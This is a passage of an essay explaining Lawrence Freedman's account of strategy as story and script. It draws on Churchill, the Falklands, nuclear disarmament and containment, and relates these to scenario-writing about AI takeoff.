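# Strategy as narrative: Lawrence Freedman's account and scenario stories about AI

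## Strategy, plan, script, narrative and scenario: what the words mean

Lawrence Freedman is a British historian of war who was a professor at King's College London for many years and served on the Chilcot Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq War. In his book *Strategy: A History* (2013), he follows the idea of strategy from chimpanzees and the Bible through Napoleon to revolutionaries and business consultants, and he concludes that a strategy has more in common with a story than with a plan. His view is relevant to advanced AI because people often argue about AI policy by telling stories about how the next few years will go. Almost everyone in these arguments uses the same few words loosely.

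### Strategy and plan

"Strategy" comes from the Greek for the art of the general, but soldiers began using the modern word only in the late eighteenth century. Freedman attributes its rapid spread to the Enlightenment idea of applying reason, and even science, to human affairs, and to Napoleon, whose success seemed to prove that a gifted general could get results no one else could. People now use the word for nearly everything. In *Strategy*, a talk on his book at the Carnegie Council, Freedman (2013) mentioned strategies for sorting out tax returns and bringing up infants, and acknowledged that his own job title at King's included the word.

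The usual definition of strategy links ends, ways and means. Ends are what someone wants, means are the resources available, and ways are the methods of using those resources to achieve the ends. A government that wants to deter an invasion (the end) might station troops along the border (the way), using two divisions and a budget (the means). *Time Marches On*, an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, treats this formula as the simplest accurate shorthand for what strategy does. Freedman accepts these elements, and a review in The Tablet (2014) quotes him describing strategy as "maintaining a balance between ends, ways and means".

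From there it is easy to think of a strategy as a plan, meaning a sequence of steps chosen in advance, each building on the last, to reach a set end with the available means. Freedman accepts that plans can work for an engineer dealing with inanimate objects, but he distrusts them in strategy because other people have wills of their own.

Freedman defines strategy as "the art of creating power". In a 2013 interview with Prospect, *The art of creating power*, he explained that a good strategy gets a better result than anyone would have expected from the resources available at the start. His simplest example is chimpanzees. A male who wants to displace the dominant male rarely attacks him alone. More often he finds a partner, and they attack together. Neither is any stronger than before, but the pair can do what neither could do alone. Such an alliance is a coalition, a group of individuals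 or organisations that act together because their interests or beliefs at least partly coincide.

Freedman told Prospect that none of the standard definitions is terribly successful and that his own probably suffers too. In *The Lion versus the Fox*, the management writer David Hurst observed that Freedman's definition helps strategists assess outcomes but gives them little guidance on how to improve them. Even assessing outcomes is difficult, because to say that a strategy created power, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. Two observers with different estimates will disagree about whether the strategist achieved anything. Anyone who credits a story about AI with changing a law or a company's conduct faces the same difficulty.

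### Script

The word "script" came into psychology from an attempt to make computers understand English. Roger Schank, who worked on artificial intelligence, and the psychologist Robert Abelson, both at Yale in the 1970s, set out the idea at length in their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*. The difficulty was that stories leave out most of what happens. If a story says that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left, any reader knows that he ate the lasagna, but a computer with only a dictionary and a grammar could not infer this.

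Schank and Abelson's answer was that readers carry a script for restaurants, which they apply without noticing. A script is an expected sequence of events for a type of situation. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, reproduced the restaurant script from the 1977 book. It has four scenes:

- Entering: the customer comes in, looks for a table and sits down.
- Ordering: the customer reads the menu and tells the waitress, who tells the cook.
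- Eating: the waitress brings the food and the customer eats it.
- Exiting: the waitress brings the bill, and the customer tips her, pays the cashier and leaves.

The script also has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner) and props such as tables and a menu. Its starting conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money. Its normal results are that the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more.

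Much of this can vary. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, an early paper on the idea, Schank described a script as a set of slots, with requirements on what can fill each one. In John's story, John fills the slot for the customer and lasagna the slot for the food. The server must be a living person, may be a man or a woman, and will not be wearing a suit of armour. The sequence of events can also branch. A customer may order from a waiter or pick dishes off a cafeteria counter, and may pay the cashier, pay the waitress or ask her to put it on the bill. Schank thought these branches come back together at the crucial points, which in a restaurant are eating and paying. Bower and colleagues thought this too strict, because a person can be in the middle of a restaurant visit without eating anything. They preferred to treat a script as a fuzzy concept with many characteristic features and few,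 if any, that define it.

Scripts also help people understand events that depart from them. In *Scripts*, a University of Texas teaching page, John orders a steak, finds that he has forgotten his wallet and has to wash dishes. The dishwashing makes sense only to someone who knows that a restaurant meal ends with payment.

People use scripts to decide what to do as well as to understand what they read. According to Bower and colleagues, someone with a goal searches memory for a script that normally achieves it, then tries to bring about the conditions for starting it. A finance ministry that has been through a bank run has something like a script for the next one, in which rumours spread, savers queue outside the branches, the central bank makes an emergency loan and a larger bank takes over the failed one. The name of the bank and the size of the loan are slots. The script is useful mainly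 because it lets officials act within hours, but they may also spend the next crisis watching for queues while savers empty their accounts by telephone. Schank and Abelson (1995), in *Knowledge and Memory*, called script-based understanding "a double-edged sword" because the more scripts people know, the more situations they feel at home in, and the more situations they fail to wonder about.

Schank's use of the word "plan" can confuse readers who come to him from military history. For Schank, a script is a fixed routine, and a plan is what people work out when no script fits. His example was a bear in an unfamiliar forest that knows what it likes to eat and has to work out how to get it. In Freedman's talk, the plan is fixed, and the strategist has to keep adjusting to what others do. Freedman's sense of "plan" is the one that matters for strategy. He also took "script" into his own field.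 The introduction to a volume on Middle Eastern leaders and Western foreign policy, which he edited with Jeffrey Michaels, is titled *Strategies, Stories and Scripts* (2013). In strategy, people use a script to understand a situation and act in it, and they can depart from it.

### Narrative and strategic narrative

A script covers a type of situation, while a narrative links particular events, actors and causes into a story. For most purposes "narrative" and "story" mean the same thing. Suppose a bank lends heavily to property developers, property prices fall, and the bank collapses. These three facts become a narrative when someone says that greedy directors chased bonuses, ignored their own risk officers and ruined thousands of savers. Someone else might use the same facts to tell a story in which a careless central bank destroyed a prudent bank by raising interest rates too fast. The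 two stories differ in plot, which the literary theorist Peter Brooks, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Uniqueness As Flexibility*, called "the design and intention of narrative".

Schank and Abelson eventually made a far larger claim, that virtually all human knowledge rests on stories. They conceded that their presentation was "probably prone to overstatement" and that no definitive body of evidence settled the question. Freedman's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people often think in stories and that a good story can move them.

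Strategic narrative is the narrower term. Freedman defined it in 2006, in a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and others have often repeated his wording. RSIS's *Goh Keng Swee Command and Staff College Seminar 2013* (2013), the record of a seminar in Singapore, gives it as a "compelling story line" that explains events convincingly and "from which inferences can be drawn". The last clause matters most because someone who tells a strategic narrative wants support for a course of action, and so tells the story so that listeners seem to reach the desired conclusion by themselves.

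On the evening a bank collapses, the finance minister goes on television and says that the bank was badly run and made a reckless bet, that the other banks are sound, and that the state guarantees every deposit. She never tells viewers to leave their savings where they are, because they can work that out. If enough of them leave their money in, the other banks survive and her account turns out to be true, or true enough. In Freedman's view, a strategic narrative is meant to get people to act in ways that make the story come true, rather than to predict what will happen.

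The Singapore seminar also noted that narratives sort people quickly into friends and enemies, which makes them useful for recruiting, and that they lose their force when deeds stop matching words. For example, a minister will not calm anybody if she has just moved her own savings abroad. Freedman warns that storytellers mostly put themselves at the centre and play down the impersonal forces that did much to shape events.

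### Scenario and forecast

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, not necessarily the one its author thinks most likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date that someone can check.

Take a bank that is still open. One analyst writes four pages in which a property lender defaults in February, a newspaper gets hold of a leaked memo, savers panic over a weekend and the bank shuts its doors on a Monday in March. That is a scenario. A second analyst writes one line: the chance that this bank fails within a year is 3%. That is a forecast. The two analysts may agree about everything. If the bank is equally likely to fail in any month, the chance of a failure next March is a twelfth of 3%, or 0.25%. If only one March failure in five would begin with a lender's default and a leaked memo, the chance of the scenario is 0.05%, about one in 2,000. In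 general:

P(the story) = P(failure within the year) × P(in March, given failure) × P(by that route, given a March failure)

No term in the product can exceed one, so every detail the first analyst adds either lowers the probability of the whole or leaves it unchanged.

One failure does not refute the second analyst, but if she gives each of a hundred similar banks a 3% chance of failing and fifteen fail, she was almost certainly wrong. A scenario can't be checked this way. It is useful for preparation, for instance when it leads a central bank to discover that nobody is on call at weekends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction and review, describes how defence planners do this. They prepare for situations that are plausible, consequential and demanding,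 such as a crisis over Taiwan, without waiting for agreement on how probable they are. The report adds that a decision-maker learns little from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether any particular action would change the figure.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend that officials treat forecasts of advanced AI as tools for structuring scenarios. This is sensible advice for a planning office, but it blurs the line between forecasts and scenarios, which ordinary readers already find hard to see. A scenario with dates in it looks like a forecast. Its author can honestly say it was only one possibility, while many readers come away believing that the events will happen on those dates.

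### Takeoff, superintelligence and three questions

The AI stories use two more terms. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and people who expect it disagree about whether it would last months or decades. The main argument for a short takeoff is that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers could help build better successors, which would do the research faster still. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues single out how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

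The length of a takeoff changes the plot. If it lasts a few months, a company or country with a slight early lead might end up far ahead of everyone, and there is little time to correct mistakes. If it lasts decades, rivals catch up, legislatures pass laws and courts hear cases, and no single month matters very much. Nobody has watched a complete takeoff, so every account of its speed is a scenario or a forecast.

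A date in a story about AI means little unless the reader knows what is supposed to happen then. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116, 69 years later.

Freedman's account suggests three questions about any such story. The first is what it led people to expect. The answer might be a script, a date or only a general direction, and it may differ from what the author intended. The second is whom it brought together, since a story can unite people who agree on little else. The third is what those people did because of it. This is the hardest to answer, because people who repeat a story might have acted the same way without it, and the evidence has to show that the story made some difference.

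## Freedman's argument that a strategy is not a plan

Freedman's objection begins with the planner's assumption that each step will go roughly as intended, since later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An engineer can improve those odds by, for example, testing a valve a thousand times and redesigning it if it sticks. If she raises the chance for each step to 99.9%, the whole sequence will succeed about 99% of the time.

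The Moon landing was an engineering problem of this kind. It was enormously difficult, but the Moon kept to its orbit and could not react to what the engineers did. The shield against Soviet nuclear missiles that President Reagan proposed in 1983 also needed rockets, computers and a great deal of money, but the Soviet Union had every reason to make it fail. It could build more missiles than the shield could stop, add decoys, or attack the satellites that guided the defence, and it could wait to see what the Americans built before choosing. An opponent looks for the weakest of the ten steps and attacks it.

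### Why the sequence breaks

In his Carnegie Council talk, Freedman said that the modern idea of strategy began with a hope of control. Early strategists thought that a general who understood war well enough could win so decisively that the enemy would have no reply. Napoleon drove back the Russian army at Borodino in 1812, but the Russians did not accept defeat, and he was stranded in a hostile country as the weather turned. In 1914 German generals planned to use the Schlieffen Plan to beat France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize. But the Belgians fought, the British sent an army, the Russians attacked sooner than the Germans expected, and the French regrouped. Germany ended up in the long war of attrition that the plan was meant to prevent.

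Once the sequence has broken, some of what the strategist wanted may be out of reach, and other things may have become possible. Freedman therefore thinks strategy starts from the current problem and works forward, whereas planning starts from an objective and works back. He wants strategists to think beyond the next step, but he expects the situation to have changed by the time they get there. In his book he quotes the management scholar Richard Rumelt, who rejected the common advice that leaders should look further ahead when things are changing fast. Rumelt argued that foresight gets worse in such conditions, so objectives should be nearer.

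Strategy continues after success, since a party that wins an election has to govern, and officers who carry out a coup have to run the country. Freedman therefore compares strategy to a soap opera, in which the end of one storyline sets up another, rather than to a three-act play, whose author can bring everything to a comfortable conclusion.

Freedman's argument is strong where nobody can list every option in advance, and much weaker in a closed contest with fixed rules. A planner could object that a good plan has branches for what the other side might do. Game theorists use the word "strategy" for a complete list of what a player will do in every situation that could arise. Anybody could write one for noughts and crosses in an afternoon, but the lists grow quickly. If each side has three options in a round, each round can go nine ways, and five rounds can unfold in 9⁵, or 59,049, ways.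 A computer could cope with that. The harder problem is that somebody has to know the options in advance, and in war and politics people invent new ones, or a country that was not involved decides to join.

### What a script adds

People still have to act on some idea of what comes next, so Freedman replaces the plan with the script, a borrowed term for an expected sequence of events, such as the one a diner follows in a restaurant. He uses the word in two senses.

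In one sense, a script is a stored expectation that a leader has picked up from experience or history. It guides quick judgement, often without the leader noticing. Freedman connects it with what psychologists call System 1, which is fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2. He writes that System 1, at its best, lets a strategist read a situation and see possibilities that others would miss. He told his Carnegie audience that experienced strategists seldom have to think hard about the right course of action, and that their effort goes into explaining it and winning others over.

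Stored scripts can also mislead. Freedman's 2013 essay *Strategies, Stories and Scripts* opens a collection on this danger, and one reviewer thought it would have helped those who conceived the invasion of Iraq. Each contributor took one Middle Eastern leader and asked how American and British leaders saw him and how he saw them, as Rugh (2013) explained in his review of *Scripting Middle East Leaders*. Another reviewer credited Freedman and Michaels with a model in which Western governments cast the same man at different times as a needed reformer, an ally of convenience or a diabolical enemy, and used slogans such as Munich and Suez when deciding what to do about him.

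Such slogans shape what a leader expects. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon wanted more. A prime minister with Munich in mind expects a dictator to meet every concession with a new demand, and so resists early. At Suez in 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt and had to withdraw under American pressure. Someone thinking of Suez expects an intervention to end in humiliation, and so stays out. The two could face the same dictator and be equally sure of opposite policies. Prime Minister Anthony Eden was thinking of the 1930s when he attacked Egypt.

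In Freedman's other sense, a script is something a strategist composes deliberately, as a writer does for actors. Suppose a union leader represents bus drivers who want higher pay. She has a stored script for strikes, which runs from a ballot through a walkout and some angry headlines to a settlement. She also composes a script for this particular dispute. On Monday she will announce that the drivers will keep the school buses running and stop all other services, because she wants parents to sympathise. The company may then make an offer, hire replacements or go to court. She has thought about each possibility but hasn't scripted what follows, because the company will choose its own response.

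Her script is firm at the beginning and loose afterwards, as Freedman recommends. Hurst quotes him as saying that strategists can anticipate only one action with any certainty, "the first move of the central player". Hurst thinks the main advantage of scripts is that they allow improvisation. He also approves of "script" as a narrower word than "narrative", because it gives people more control over meaning and leads naturally to a performance, which people in a company then have to carry out.

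Both senses can be present in one person's thinking. Stout (2013), in *Strategy from Achilles to the RAND Corporation*, quotes Freedman's suggestion that strategy is a System 2 process "engaged in a tussle with System 1 thinking". The union leader may feel that this company always gives in after a week. She ought to test that feeling through deliberate thinking, perhaps by asking whether the new owners have ever faced a strike, but she may instead use it to find clever reasons for what she already wanted to do. Freedman's account allows for both, and it gives her no way to tell by introspection which she is doing.

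Freedman also suggests thinking of strategy as "a story about power told in the future tense". Stout gives the rest of the phrase, in which the story is told from the perspective of a leading character. It is a story because each event has to lead to the next. The parents sympathise, so the city council presses the company, so the company makes an offer. It is about power because the drivers should end up with more influence than their numbers and savings would suggest. It is in the future tense because the strategist, unlike a historian, doesn't yet know what will happen. It has a leading character because the strategist controls only that character's actions. The union leader can hope that the company's lawyers will hesitate, but can't make them do so as a playwright could.

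### Churchill in 1940

Freedman's best example is Winston Churchill, who became British prime minister on 10 May 1940, the day Germany attacked France and the Low Countries. Within six weeks France had asked for an armistice. A plan for victory would have required a believable explanation of how Britain and its empire could defeat a Germany that controlled most of western Europe, and nobody had one. According to Freedman, Churchill's strategy at that point "was not about winning", only about survival.

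Survival was a goal that Britain's leaders had to choose. In late May the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers directing the war, argued over whether to find out through Italy what peace terms Hitler might offer. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to explore the idea. Churchill opposed it because he thought a country that had started bargaining would find it hard to go back to fighting.

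Churchill's other aim was to bring the United States into the war. Freedman says that Churchill saw this need from his first day and cultivated President Roosevelt. In September 1940 Roosevelt handed over fifty old destroyers in exchange for the use of bases, and in March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let him supply Britain without immediate payment. Then, in June 1941, Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Churchill had detested the Bolsheviks for more than twenty years, but he welcomed them as allies at once. He said that if Hitler invaded Hell he would have a good word for Satan in the House of Commons. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and a few days later Hitler declared war on the United States.

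Churchill could not have scheduled most of this, because Roosevelt, Hitler and the Japanese government made the decisive moves. That supports Freedman's view of plans, but it also makes Churchill's contribution hard to measure. A less skilful prime minister who merely refused to make peace might also have had American and Soviet allies by the end of 1941. The best case for Churchill is a modest one, that by keeping Britain in the war and Roosevelt interested, he ensured that Britain could still benefit when others blundered and that the Americans had already begun to help it.

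Churchill also had a distant goal, though no fixed route to it. In his first speech to the House of Commons as prime minister, he said that his aim was victory, whatever the cost. His example suggests that strategists don't have to choose between caring about the present problem and caring about a distant objective, as Freedman sometimes implies they do.

### Why coalitions rank above cleverness

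Churchill's search for allies fits Freedman's wider advice to the weak to find friends before relying on cleverness. Freedman partly blames the popularity of cleverness on Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war. He reduces Sun Tzu's method to doing the opposite of what the opponent expects, and thinks it appeals to everybody's vanity but works only until the opponent turns out to be just as clever.

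Freedman makes his case through the story of David and Goliath. David's sling was a brilliant surprise, but if the stone had bounced off Goliath's armour, he would have had nothing left. He also needed the Philistines to accept defeat after the death of one man, when they could have attacked anyway. And the trick could work only once, because the next giant would come better prepared. A reputation for trickery is also a handicap. Odysseus, the cunning hero of Greek legend, became so famous for deceit that nobody believed him.

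An ally is useful even when the enemy expects the alliance, and the Germans knew that Churchill was courting the Americans. Allies need not be friends, since Freedman asks only for a "coincidence of interest". He notes that much of the strategic literature contains surprisingly little about partnerships, and suspects this is because books sell better when they promise readers that they can outwit everyone else.

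Stout thinks Freedman is "on shaky ground" here. He argues that every situation contains some unexpected move and that the strategist's job is to find it. He also complains that the book leaves out covert action and what Soviet officials called active measures, meaning secret operations to influence other countries. This complaint about coverage is reasonable, but it doesn't quite answer Freedman, who worries about staking everything on one trick. The Allies deceived Hitler about where they would land in France in 1944, but they had a vast army ready in case the deception failed.

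Freedman's favourite remedy for weakness is to gather allies, but this makes detailed planning even harder. Allies make their own decisions, so the more of them a strategist has, the more people may upset the next step. Churchill and Stalin, for example, agreed on defeating Germany but on very little else.

### Distant goals, railways and opportunism

At the Carnegie Council, Nawaf Salam, then Lebanon's ambassador to the United Nations, put a good objection to Freedman. He said that idealists and revolutionaries pursue goals rather than starting from the problem in front of them. They also count on resources they may be able to mobilise along the way, so what they have at the start isn't decisive.

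Freedman agreed that ideals matter. They inform the moves people make, and nobody can persuade others on a purely cynical basis. He had seen this in the student movements of the 1960s, which achieved little politically but greatly changed social attitudes, partly because the students lived differently. But he held that people who act solely for a distant goal are likely to be frustrated, and that change doesn't happen that way. He said revolutionaries talk endlessly about strategy but act quite differently "when their moments come", as in 1917.

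The Russian Revolution partly supports Freedman's argument. Lenin's party had long wanted the state to own the land, and many of its members distrusted the peasants' wish for their own farms. In October 1917 the new government let the peasants take the estates, using a programme that came largely from a rival party. But Lenin had also spent some fifteen years building an organisation for a revolution whose date he could not predict, and without it he could hardly have used the opportunity. Salam's point about potential resources also holds, and it fits Freedman's own definition of strategy as the art of creating power.

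Freedman has more reason than most to be sceptical of revolutionaries. In *On Strategists and Strategies*, Freedman (2026) recalls arriving at university in 1967, sure that the world was ready for a great transformation, and reading extensively about rebels. He found them brave and admirable, but nearly all of them had failed. His observation is fair, though most people who try to overthrow a state would fail under any theory of strategy.

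Plans work better when nobody can disrupt them. In the early 1960s, Freedman says, America's biggest companies had such large market shares that antitrust law did more than rivals to limit their growth. The writers who advised them on strategy focused on how to organise the company and hardly used the word "competition". That changed in the 1970s, when Japanese and German manufacturers began taking their customers. The companies' planners were as capable as before, but they now faced competitors who reacted to what the companies did.

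Logistics is another case. In a comment on a review of Freedman's book, the military historian James Levy pointed to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who famously observed that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Moltke still planned the mobilisation and first deployment of his armies with great care, and Levy credits small advantages in these with winning the wars of 1866 and 1870–71. Moltke's trains ran behind his own lines, where the Austrians and the French could not reach them.

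When asked about the Iraq War, Freedman said his view was "not an argument against preparation". In *Sir Lawrence Freedman on the Evolution of Strategy*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he cited Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is essential, because working through the possibilities helps people recognise when things have turned out differently. A fire brigade that has drilled in a school will fight a fire there better, even if it starts in a room nobody thought of.

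A harsher criticism is that Freedman has left strategy with almost nothing in it. Satyajit Das, a former banker who writes about finance, asked in his review, *Strategy – The Idea of an Idea of an Idea*, whether strategy in this reduced form is more than "alert and resourceful opportunism". He added that treating strategy as narrative turns it, perhaps appropriately, into a soap opera. He also asked what would happen if all the players had read the same book and followed its advice, and thought Freedman had left such questions unanswered.

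The soap opera is Freedman's own comparison, so that jibe does not weaken his argument. The charge of opportunism is more serious, but Churchill's conduct suggests an answer, which is that a strategist, unlike an opportunist, has reasons to pass up some chances. In 1940 Churchill had opportunities to explore terms with Hitler and to court Roosevelt. A pure opportunist would have kept both open. Churchill rejected the first because it would have ruined his prospects for the second and for everything he hoped to do later.

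Freedman says that strategy is about choice. He told the Carnegie audience that public strategy documents are "always pretty useless" because they list everything the organisation would like and name no opponents. In a lecture for RSIS, the Singapore school of international studies, he said that governments find it hard to choose because each part of government has its own aims, and a strategy that tries to satisfy them all loses coherence.

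But people can only choose well if they look beyond the immediate problem, which brings the long-term goal back in. Freedman accepts this when pressed, and told Prospect that "it makes sense to keep your goals in mind". He objects to fixing the route and to treating the goal as beyond revision, which is a milder position than claiming that strategy is about problems and not goals. Many sensible planners would agree with him, and much of the dispute is about the meaning of the word "plan".

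### The master strategist

Freedman gave a chapter of his book to what he called the myth of the master strategist, the rare person who can control strategy despite its difficulty. Colin Gray, a British-American strategic theorist, and Harry Yarger of the US Army War College described a strategist with the breadth to grasp a conflict as a whole. Gray once wrote that the job lay far above the pay grade of more than 99.9% of the people in any army.

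Daniel Steed, a lecturer in strategy at the University of Exeter, defended the idea in *Finding Strategic Man*, published in War on the Rocks. His main example was Alexander the Great, who in Steed's telling secured Greece by rapid marches, defeated the Persian fleet by capturing its ports, and kept conquered peoples quiet by respecting their religion and leaving much of their local government alone. Steed admitted that such figures are rarer in modern democracies, which deliberately keep generals out of politics and whose politicians seldom know much about war. But he thought Eisenhower, Thatcher and Reagan had all managed it well enough, and he said he was asking only for "good enough", not for a supreme being.

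Freedman (2014), in *The Master Strategist is Still a Myth*, replied that strategies seldom come from professional strategists. They come mostly from leaders who must act quickly on incomplete information and can't foresee the indirect effects of what they do. He noted that Alexander inherited an empire, that his career lasted barely thirteen years, and that his successors did not sustain what he achieved. If Churchill had died in the 1930s, Freedman wrote, people would remember him as a brilliant failure with flawed judgement. Steed is also too kind to Alexander in places. The Spartan king Agis III led a rising in Greece while Alexander was campaigning in Asia, yet Steed claims that Alexander never faced a revolt behind his lines.

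Their most useful disagreement concerns the Falklands War of 1982, which Steed counts among Thatcher's successes. Freedman, who wrote Britain's official history of the campaign, says Thatcher had paid little attention to the dispute and did not expect Argentina to invade. Her first priority was to save her government, which might have fallen if the head of the navy, Sir Henry Leach, had not told her that Britain could send a task force quickly. Leach also advised loading the ships with whatever they could carry, because nobody knew what they would have to do on arrival. At first the fleet was meant to strengthen Britain's position in negotiations. At one point Thatcher accepted that the islands might not return to British administration, and Freedman thinks Argentina could have left Britain with a humiliating failure if its negotiating and military planning had been better.

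Thatcher's handling of the Falklands War illustrates Freedman's argument. She began with an immediate problem, made a first move that kept several possibilities open, and adjusted her aims as she went. Freedman credits her for holding her nerve, but her success also depended partly on Argentine mistakes, which makes it weak evidence of mastery.

Freedman identifies three obstacles to finding a master strategist. The qualities required are very demanding, they show only in the right circumstances, and those circumstances pass. So he would rather look for good strategy than great strategists. He mentions Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, who took over in 1945 and did surprisingly well, although nobody would have picked either as a new Alexander the Great. He also allows that a particular crisis may suit somebody stubborn, autocratic and narrowly focused.

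That last concession leaves Freedman's advice with an exception nobody can spot in advance, but it hardly helps Steed, whose problem is the evidence. If "good enough" means that things turned out well, every lucky leader qualifies, so Steed would need examples of people who showed foresight before the outcome was known. Steed also charged Freedman with looking through a liberal-democratic prism, and suggested that master strategists might arise more easily under other political systems. Freedman's essay mentions this without discussing it further. A year earlier, though, he had given a reason to doubt it when he told the Carnegie audience that a regime frightened of its own people loses track of what they think, which makes it vulnerable when things change.

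### When a script becomes as rigid as a plan

Freedman prefers scripts partly because people can depart from them, though in practice they may not. Benedict Wilkinson, who wrote his doctorate under Freedman, applied the idea to militant groups in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Yemen in *Scripts of Terror*. According to its publisher, the book identifies several strategic scripts, including ones for survival, for winning supporters and for a long campaign of attrition. The groups often fell short of their political ambitions whichever script they followed, yet they repeatedly returned to terrorism.

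Taken at face value, this suggests that scripts are no more flexible than plans. A group with a written timetable can at least check it against events. A group that follows a stored script may not notice that it is following one, and can explain each failure as bad luck or treachery. Scripts also put social pressure on people. Eickers, in *Scripts and Social Cognition*, describes them as normative, meaning that they concern what people in a given role ought to do as well as what they usually do. A militant leader who calls off the violence may look like a coward to his own followers, even if he is right.

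Another possible explanation is that small groups with enormous ambitions have few good options. A group that can't win elections or raise an army may return to violence because it sees nothing better. Its failure would then show that its means are too small for its ends, and would be little evidence that its thinking is rigid. Cases in which a group passed up a plainly better option would help separate the two explanations.

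A reviewer for E-International Relations found it hard at times to tell the script from the strategy, and asked whether militants write their own scripts or take them from wider myths and what other groups have done. If an analyst infers the script from what a group did, and then uses the script to explain what it did, the explanation is circular. The analyst can avoid this by first finding the script in other evidence, such as speeches, training manuals or private letters, and then checking whether the group acts on it.

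### Two scripts for nuclear disarmament

Harries and Wilkinson (2017), in *Strategic Scripts and Nuclear Disarmament*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons, the subject on which Freedman made his name. Their chapter appeared in *The Art of Creating Power*, a book of essays on his work. They describe two scripts, "stable reduction" and "disarmament", that frame how people think about getting rid of the weapons.

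In arms control, stability means that neither side can gain by striking first, because the other would still have enough weapons left to retaliate. In the stable-reduction script, broadly, the two sides negotiate, cut their arsenals by an agreed number, check that neither has gained an advantage, and negotiate again. Deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps each side from attacking, continues throughout. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher 2019) does not use the idea of scripts, but it describes how supporters of arms control have argued since the Cold War that deep cuts are necessary for strategic stability. Gallagher says this way of thinking produced some successful treaties but now hinders more than it helps, because it treats arms control as a mainly technical matter of adjusting forces so that deterrence works better.

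In the disarmament script, the weapons themselves are the danger and the story ends when nobody has any. In *Is 'old school' nuclear disarmament dead?*, Freedman gives an example from the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, awarded to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Beatrice Fihn, who accepted the prize, used her lecture to offer humanity a choice between the end of nuclear weapons and the end of us, in language Freedman found familiar.

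Suppose two countries with 1,500 warheads each agree to cut to 1,000 each. Someone following the stable-reduction script sees a success and may be content to stop there for a decade. Someone following the disarmament script sees 2,000 warheads still to eliminate, and perhaps a treaty that makes keeping them look respectable. Each recognizes a risk that the other plays down.

Supporters of stable reduction worry about the last few cuts, which could be the most dangerous unless inspectors can find nearly every hidden warhead. If both sides have 1,000 warheads, a country that secretly keeps ten more gains almost nothing, but if both are supposed to have none, those ten give it a monopoly. Disarmers worry about the risk of waiting. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Nobody knows the true yearly figure,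 but any figure that stays well above zero makes nuclear war likely over a long enough time.

Governments have followed both scripts. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and they have relied on deterrence ever since. Harries and Wilkinson trace this coexistence to opposite instinctive reactions to the weapons. They think that scripts can help to explore and even promote disarmament, but they call these two fragile as tools of both analysis and strategy. For example, if a diplomat presents each arms cut as a step towards zero, she alarms the generals whose agreement she needs for the next one. If she presents it as a way of making deterrence safer, she may lose the support of the campaigners who pressed for the treaty.

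## Containment, the war on terror and Iraq: what official narratives gained and hid

A government that needs the support of both generals and campaigners can try telling a story that both will accept. If it succeeds, it gets a shared diagnosis of the problem, a priority, some allies and an obvious first step. Such stories usually leave things out, especially chance, causes that no leader controls, the other side's story and the ways the policy might fail. American and British foreign policy since 1945 provides an example of each.

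### Containment

In July 1947 the journal Foreign Affairs published "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", an article signed only "X". Its author, George Kennan, was a serving American diplomat and could not use his name. He wrote that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their dictatorship at home, and that they would push patiently wherever they met no resistance. If the West kept blocking each push, he argued, Soviet power would eventually mellow or break up. Kennan asked his readers to suppose that this would take ten to fifteen years, but it took more than forty.

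Anne-Marie Slaughter ran policy planning at the State Department from 2009 to 2011, a job Kennan was the first to hold. In her preface to the Wilson Center's *A National Strategic Narrative* (2011), she summed up the popular version of the story, in which the United States led the free world against communism, limited Soviet expansion, and built as prosperous and just a society as it could at home. She admitted that governments often departed from this story in practice, but credited it with keeping a loose consensus between the two parties for forty years.

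The diagnosis was useful because people could accept it for different reasons, without agreeing on what containment required. Republican senators who distrusted foreign aid could vote for it as a defence against communism, and British Labour ministers who had just nationalised the coal mines could join the same alliance. Kennan later complained that readers had taken a mainly political idea for a military one. By 1950 a government paper, NSC 68, was recommending a version led by the Defense Department. *The Pentagon Pitches Its New Strategic Narrative* (2012), a hostile article, argues that the story's real function was to win support at home for military spending and wars abroad.

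The Cold War consensus probably lasted less than forty years. Krebs (2015), in *How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall*, notes that people usually date it from the late 1940s to the late 1960s, when the Vietnam War is supposed to have broken it. To check this, Krebs, a political scientist, had students code a sample of newspaper editorials from each year. *Tracing the Cold War consensus* (2015) reports that a shared account of the Communist enemy and of a closely connected world became dominant only in the early 1950s and fell apart in the early 1960s, before President Johnson escalated in Vietnam.

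Slaughter describes a general willingness to oppose the Soviet Union, while Krebs describes one agreed account of who the enemy was and how events fitted together. If both are right, the policy of containment lasted about a quarter of a century longer than agreement on that account.

### The war on terror and its replacements

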